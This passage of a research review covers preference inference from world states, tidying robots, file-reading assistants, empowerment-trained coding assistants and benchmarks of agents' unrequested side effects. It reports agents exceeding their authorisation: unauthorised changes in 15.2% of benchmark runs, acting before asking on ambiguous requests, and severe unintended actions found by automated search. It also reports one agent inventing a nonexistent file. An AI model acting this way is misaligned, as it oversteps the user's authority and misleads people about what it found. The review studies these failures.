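| Hopper, penalised for falling | 3363 | 1850 (634) | 2537 (363) | 990 (9) |

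The pendulum result is weaker evidence for simulating the past than it appears, because a mean of 303 with a standard error of 299 implies that one run scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. Deep RLSP also had extra help on this task. The pole falls almost immediately under random actions, so the researchers added examples of expert balancing to the data Deep RLSP used to learn its features and backward model.

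On the backward-running cheetah, AverageFeatures reached 93% of the original policy's score and Deep RLSP only 43%. Lindner, Shah and colleagues suggest that a single state already specifies running very well, so there is little to gain from working out how the cheetah got there. The formula for AverageFeatures suggests a further explanation. Its reward is

$$r(s) = \frac{\phi(s_0)}{\lVert \phi(s_0) \rVert} \cdot \phi(s)$$

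so a state with the same features as $s_0$ but twice as large earns twice the reward. For a running robot, overshooting the observed state may simply mean running faster. A balancing pole has nothing to gain from overshooting.

Deep RLSP did better on behaviour that is harder to specify. The researchers tested it on states from a cheetah balancing on its front leg and from one making large leaps, and AverageFeatures reproduced neither behaviour. Deep RLSP learned to balance from a single state, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. From a single leaping state it learned only erratic hops, and it needed 50 states to come close to the original. The researchers suspect that leaping is harder to infer because a cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be making many different jumps, whereas a balancing cheetah's joints move slowly, which shows that it is not doing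 a flip. They judged these results by watching videos because their attempt at a numerical measure was inconclusive.

In the balancing and leaping experiments, policies trained longer on the inferred reward performed worse than the policies Deep RLSP learned while inferring it. After the longer training, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or flip forwards. This fits Shah's view that an agent should not treat an inferred reward as its only goal.

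The MuJoCo tasks contained nothing to protect and no disaster to prevent, so the researchers also tested Deep RLSP in the 2019 gridworlds. They gave it the original hand-written features, because a door in these rooms is just a location and nothing would lead an autoencoder to treat it as special. Deep RLSP behaved like RLSP in every room, including putting the last battery in the toy train. AverageFeatures inferred that batteries should not be used up, because the observed room still had one, and did not keep the train powered. The researchers chose the weight on the inferred reward by raising it from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. This relied on knowing that the specified reward alone led to bad behaviour, which a robot in Alice's house would not know.

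The fix therefore depended on simulating the past, but it was tested in the same small room with the same hand-supplied features.

An experiment in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) suggests that learned features may miss what people care about. An agent in a gridworld collects apples, and a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back when it thinks the agent has taken too many. The agent can switch on an electric fence to scare the human away, but the fence carries a penalty, so the agent benefits from predicting when the human is about to get angry. Wichers trained classifiers on 50 labelled examples to predict whether the human was satisfied. Wichers reports their accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen satisfied case above a randomly chosen unsatisfied one, so guessing scores 0.5.

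| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations of the trained agent | 0.93 |
| Image of the gridworld | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| Compressed image from an autoencoder | 0.60 |

The autoencoder reconstructed the scene well enough for someone to count the apples, but its features were the least useful for predicting how the human felt. The agent's own activations were much better for this, although the agent had learned about the human's moods only to know when to use the fence. Deep RLSP gets its features from a network similar to the autoencoder.

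### Robots that tidy up

State inference has a more practical use in household robotics, where a robot putting away the shopping can guess where each item goes from how the shelves are already arranged. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements from 72 people, who each organised six sets of household objects in a pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. In the test, a program receives a partly filled arrangement and must place the missing objects where that person had put them. Some programs also receive the person's other arrangements.

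Their own program, ContextSortLM, uses GPT-4 to turn the earlier arrangements into a set of preferences that can include several acceptable places for the same object. The score is the share of objects that end up on the surface the person chose:

| Program | Evidence about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | earlier arrangements and current one | 0.59 |
| APRICOT-NonInteractive | earlier arrangements and current one | 0.53 |
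| TidyBot-Random | one earlier arrangement | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | current arrangement only | 0.37, or 0.31 in a new kind of environment |

Part of the difference arises because the first three programs use GPT-4, while ConSOR is a specialised model trained on the dataset. But a single, half-empty shelf also contains little information. When the current arrangement held many objects, ConSOR made about as few errors as TidyBot-Random.

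All four programs learn from finished states instead of recordings of people tidying, which makes them the closest current work to RLSP. None of them simulates how the objects got there. They don't need to, because the participants placed every object on purpose and left out those they considered irrelevant. The shelves contain no dust, no mess that Bob was too busy to clear and no compromise between housemates. Even so, a coffee mug left in the fridge can mislead ContextSortLM, whereas RLSP could discount the mug because it models a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

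People also find it hard to infer these preferences. Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 online raters to judge the programs' predictions. For cabinets with identical shelves in rows and columns, 27% of the raters thought no prediction perfectly matched the person's preferences. Some of those who rejected every prediction said the preferences were unclear.

The robot in this test already knows which objects to put away, so it never has to decide whether anyone wants them moved. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds this decision. Its robot first judges whether anything is out of place, and it can decline to place an object if placing it would go against the user's preferences. A small model of the user's habits handles the clear cases, and the robot consults a language model when the small model is uncertain.

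### Assistants that read files and screens

In *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can infer a person's habits and preferences from the files on their computer, which the person has arranged over the years. They interviewed more than 100 people and combined some of their files to create three fictional owners: a student, a legal executive and a financial analyst. The collection contains over 2,000 files, including photos, voice memos, calendars and emails. Agents answer 581 questions, which require either facts from the files or a profile of the owner, such as their weekly routine.

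The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, answered 62.8% of the factual questions correctly but only 48.3% of the profile questions. It scored 55% on those for the legal executive and the analyst each, and 35% for the student, whose files involved more friends and informal records. The systems date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The files may also be easier to interpret than most people's, because the researchers kept only participants whose files showed stable patterns of behaviour.

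One question asked what the owner usually does each week for their health, and different systems got it wrong in different ways:

- A simple retrieval program found an annual report from Walmart, possibly because the report mentioned health, and concluded that there was no evidence.
- An agent running GPT-5.2 invented a health journal and then said it could not open the file.
- ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records but attributed the routine in them to the owner's pet.

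In the last case, the agent found the right evidence but did not identify whom it was about. RLSP can also attribute work to the wrong person in a shared house, because it assumes one person did all of it.

These agents infer preferences from a state that holds much more information than an intact vase. Calendars and emails are dated and record what people did, so the agent does not have to simulate the past. Other assistants observe behaviour directly. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a program that watches a person's screen and infers statements about their preferences, each with a level of confidence. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that learns from its user's behaviour. The final prompt includes an instruction not to treat a recurring task as a preference; someone who fills in expense forms every Friday may hate doing it.

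Inferring preferences from recorded behaviour is still difficult, although Shah expected it to reveal more than a single state does. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tests whether models can identify the preference behind demonstrations, such as going to the sink before using a knife. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified about 63% of preferences between options and 52% of preferences about the order of actions. These figures cannot be compared directly with those from *HippoCamp*, which uses a different task.

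### Leaving decisions to people

Some researchers train assistants to increase what a person can do, without inferring the person's preferences. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this to programming. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that contains a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

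The training data are finished programs. From a random point *n* in a program, the method takes the longest continuation that a language model $\hat{\pi}$ considers sufficiently predictable:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \big\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\big\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far, and η sets how much uncertainty the method accepts. With η = 0.32, the continuation needs a probability above 0.80. If the next three words each have probability 0.95 and the fourth has probability 0.3, the continuation's probability falls from 0.86 after three words to 0.26 after four, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

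Predictable actions contribute little to empowerment because they carry little information about what happens next. A programmer's influence on the future text cannot exceed the uncertainty about what they will type. The assistant writes the predictable parts and leaves the choices that matter to the programmer.

In a study with 18 programmers, Ellis and colleagues compared the method with an untrained assistant whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) each.

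| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The assistant learned from recorded text and did not infer anyone's goals. Another language model wrote the training programs, so the recorded behaviour was not human. All the tasks were competition problems, which are shorter and more uniform than most software.

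Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could take an action themselves when a person would predictably take it. They did not test this, but it would offer a new way to tell a rescue from meddling. The robot would close the valve in Alice's flooding kitchen because almost anyone nearby would do so, and it would leave a diner's sushi on the belt because almost no diner would knock their own sushi off. The robot would need to predict accurately what people do in emergencies, and it would hesitate in a disaster so unusual that people's reactions were hard to predict.

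Other work looks at the options of people whom the assistant is not serving. The gridworld study by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues measures an assistant's effect on these bystanders against a reference assistant. If the reference acts randomly, neglect can count as harm, which it never does under an inaction baseline. Suppose boxes have trapped a bystander, who has 0 bits of empowerment, and a random assistant would free them half the time and give them 2 bits. An assistant that ignores the bystander causes an average loss of 1 bit compared with the random assistant, but no loss compared with one that does nothing.

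*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals and has an AI increase it for people in general. The method assumes that the AI already has a decent probabilistic model of the world, much as Deep RLSP needed its simulator.

### Unrequested side effects in software

Agents that use email, calendars and web browsers now cause side effects outside the laboratory's gridworlds, and several benchmarks measure them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines collateral damage as every change an agent makes that the user has not authorised:

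$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

$W(\tau)$ is the set of changes made in a run $\tau$. $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ contains a few bookkeeping changes. A program replays the run and compares the sets, so no person or language model has to judge the result. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent cancels the whole series, cancelling the other meetings counts as damage.

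The agents reached the user's goal in 89.2% of all 2,211 runs and caused damage in 15.2%. About half of the damage was visible to people outside the workspace. They were instructed to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of the runs with ambiguous requests they made a change before asking.

Models that were good at the task could still cause damage often. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 caused damage in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Damage was also about twice as common for items that belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as for items that stood alone. These links may give an agent more chances to take extra actions that seem helpful.

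Someone had to list the authorised changes for each of the benchmark's 201 tasks, which is easier than listing them for an agent that will meet new situations. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, often cannot be anticipated before an agent attempts the task. It therefore recommends a separate check of each completed run. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) presents an automated search for harmless instructions that lead agents to behave unsafely. The search found severe unintended actions by several leading agents.

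### The missing rescue test

None of the main studies of 2025 and 2026 described here tests whether an agent will prevent a disaster that nobody asked it to prevent:

| Study | Source of information about people | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ramachandruni and Chernova | finished arrangements of objects | the robot only places objects it was given |
| *HippoCamp* | files left on a computer, many of them dated records | the agent only answers questions |
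| Ellis and colleagues | recorded program text | the assistant only suggests code, which the person can reject |
| Yang, Cakmak and colleagues | people's control over what happens next | the assistant works for one user, and nothing goes wrong by default |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | the request and the current state of the tools | any unrequested change counts as damage |

The office benchmark would even penalise an agent for preventing harm. Suppose an agent is answering a customer's email and notices that a faulty clean-up job will delete the company's only copy of its accounts in ten minutes. The benchmark records collateral damage if the agent cancels the job, but gives it a perfect score if it sends the email and lets the job run. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states explicitly that the benchmark measures compliance with an authorisation, not the resulting harm.

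The benchmark *SEAM* (2026) comes closer, because its agents have to recognise everyday dangers that the user has not mentioned. Each danger becomes apparent only when the agent combines two harmless facts. In an invented example, a user asks for a walnut cake for a party, and a message elsewhere says that a guest is allergic to nuts. The benchmark's 150 rules cover allergies, medication, pregnancy, accessibility and child safety. But in such a case the agent would cause the harm by carrying out its task, so it could keep everyone safe by doing nothing, which would not work for a burst pipe.

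A proper test would include two versions of the office task, one in which cancelling the clean-up job is a rescue and one in which it is meddling. In the first, the job is about to delete the only copy of the accounts by mistake. In the second, the user has scheduled the job to delete old drafts and has noted this in the calendar. An agent with an inaction baseline would leave the job running in both versions and be right only about the drafts. An agent that preserves as many future options as possible would cancel the job both times, because that preserves the files, but this is right only for the accounts. To pass both versions, an agent would have to find the calendar entry and infer from it that the user wants the drafts deleted.
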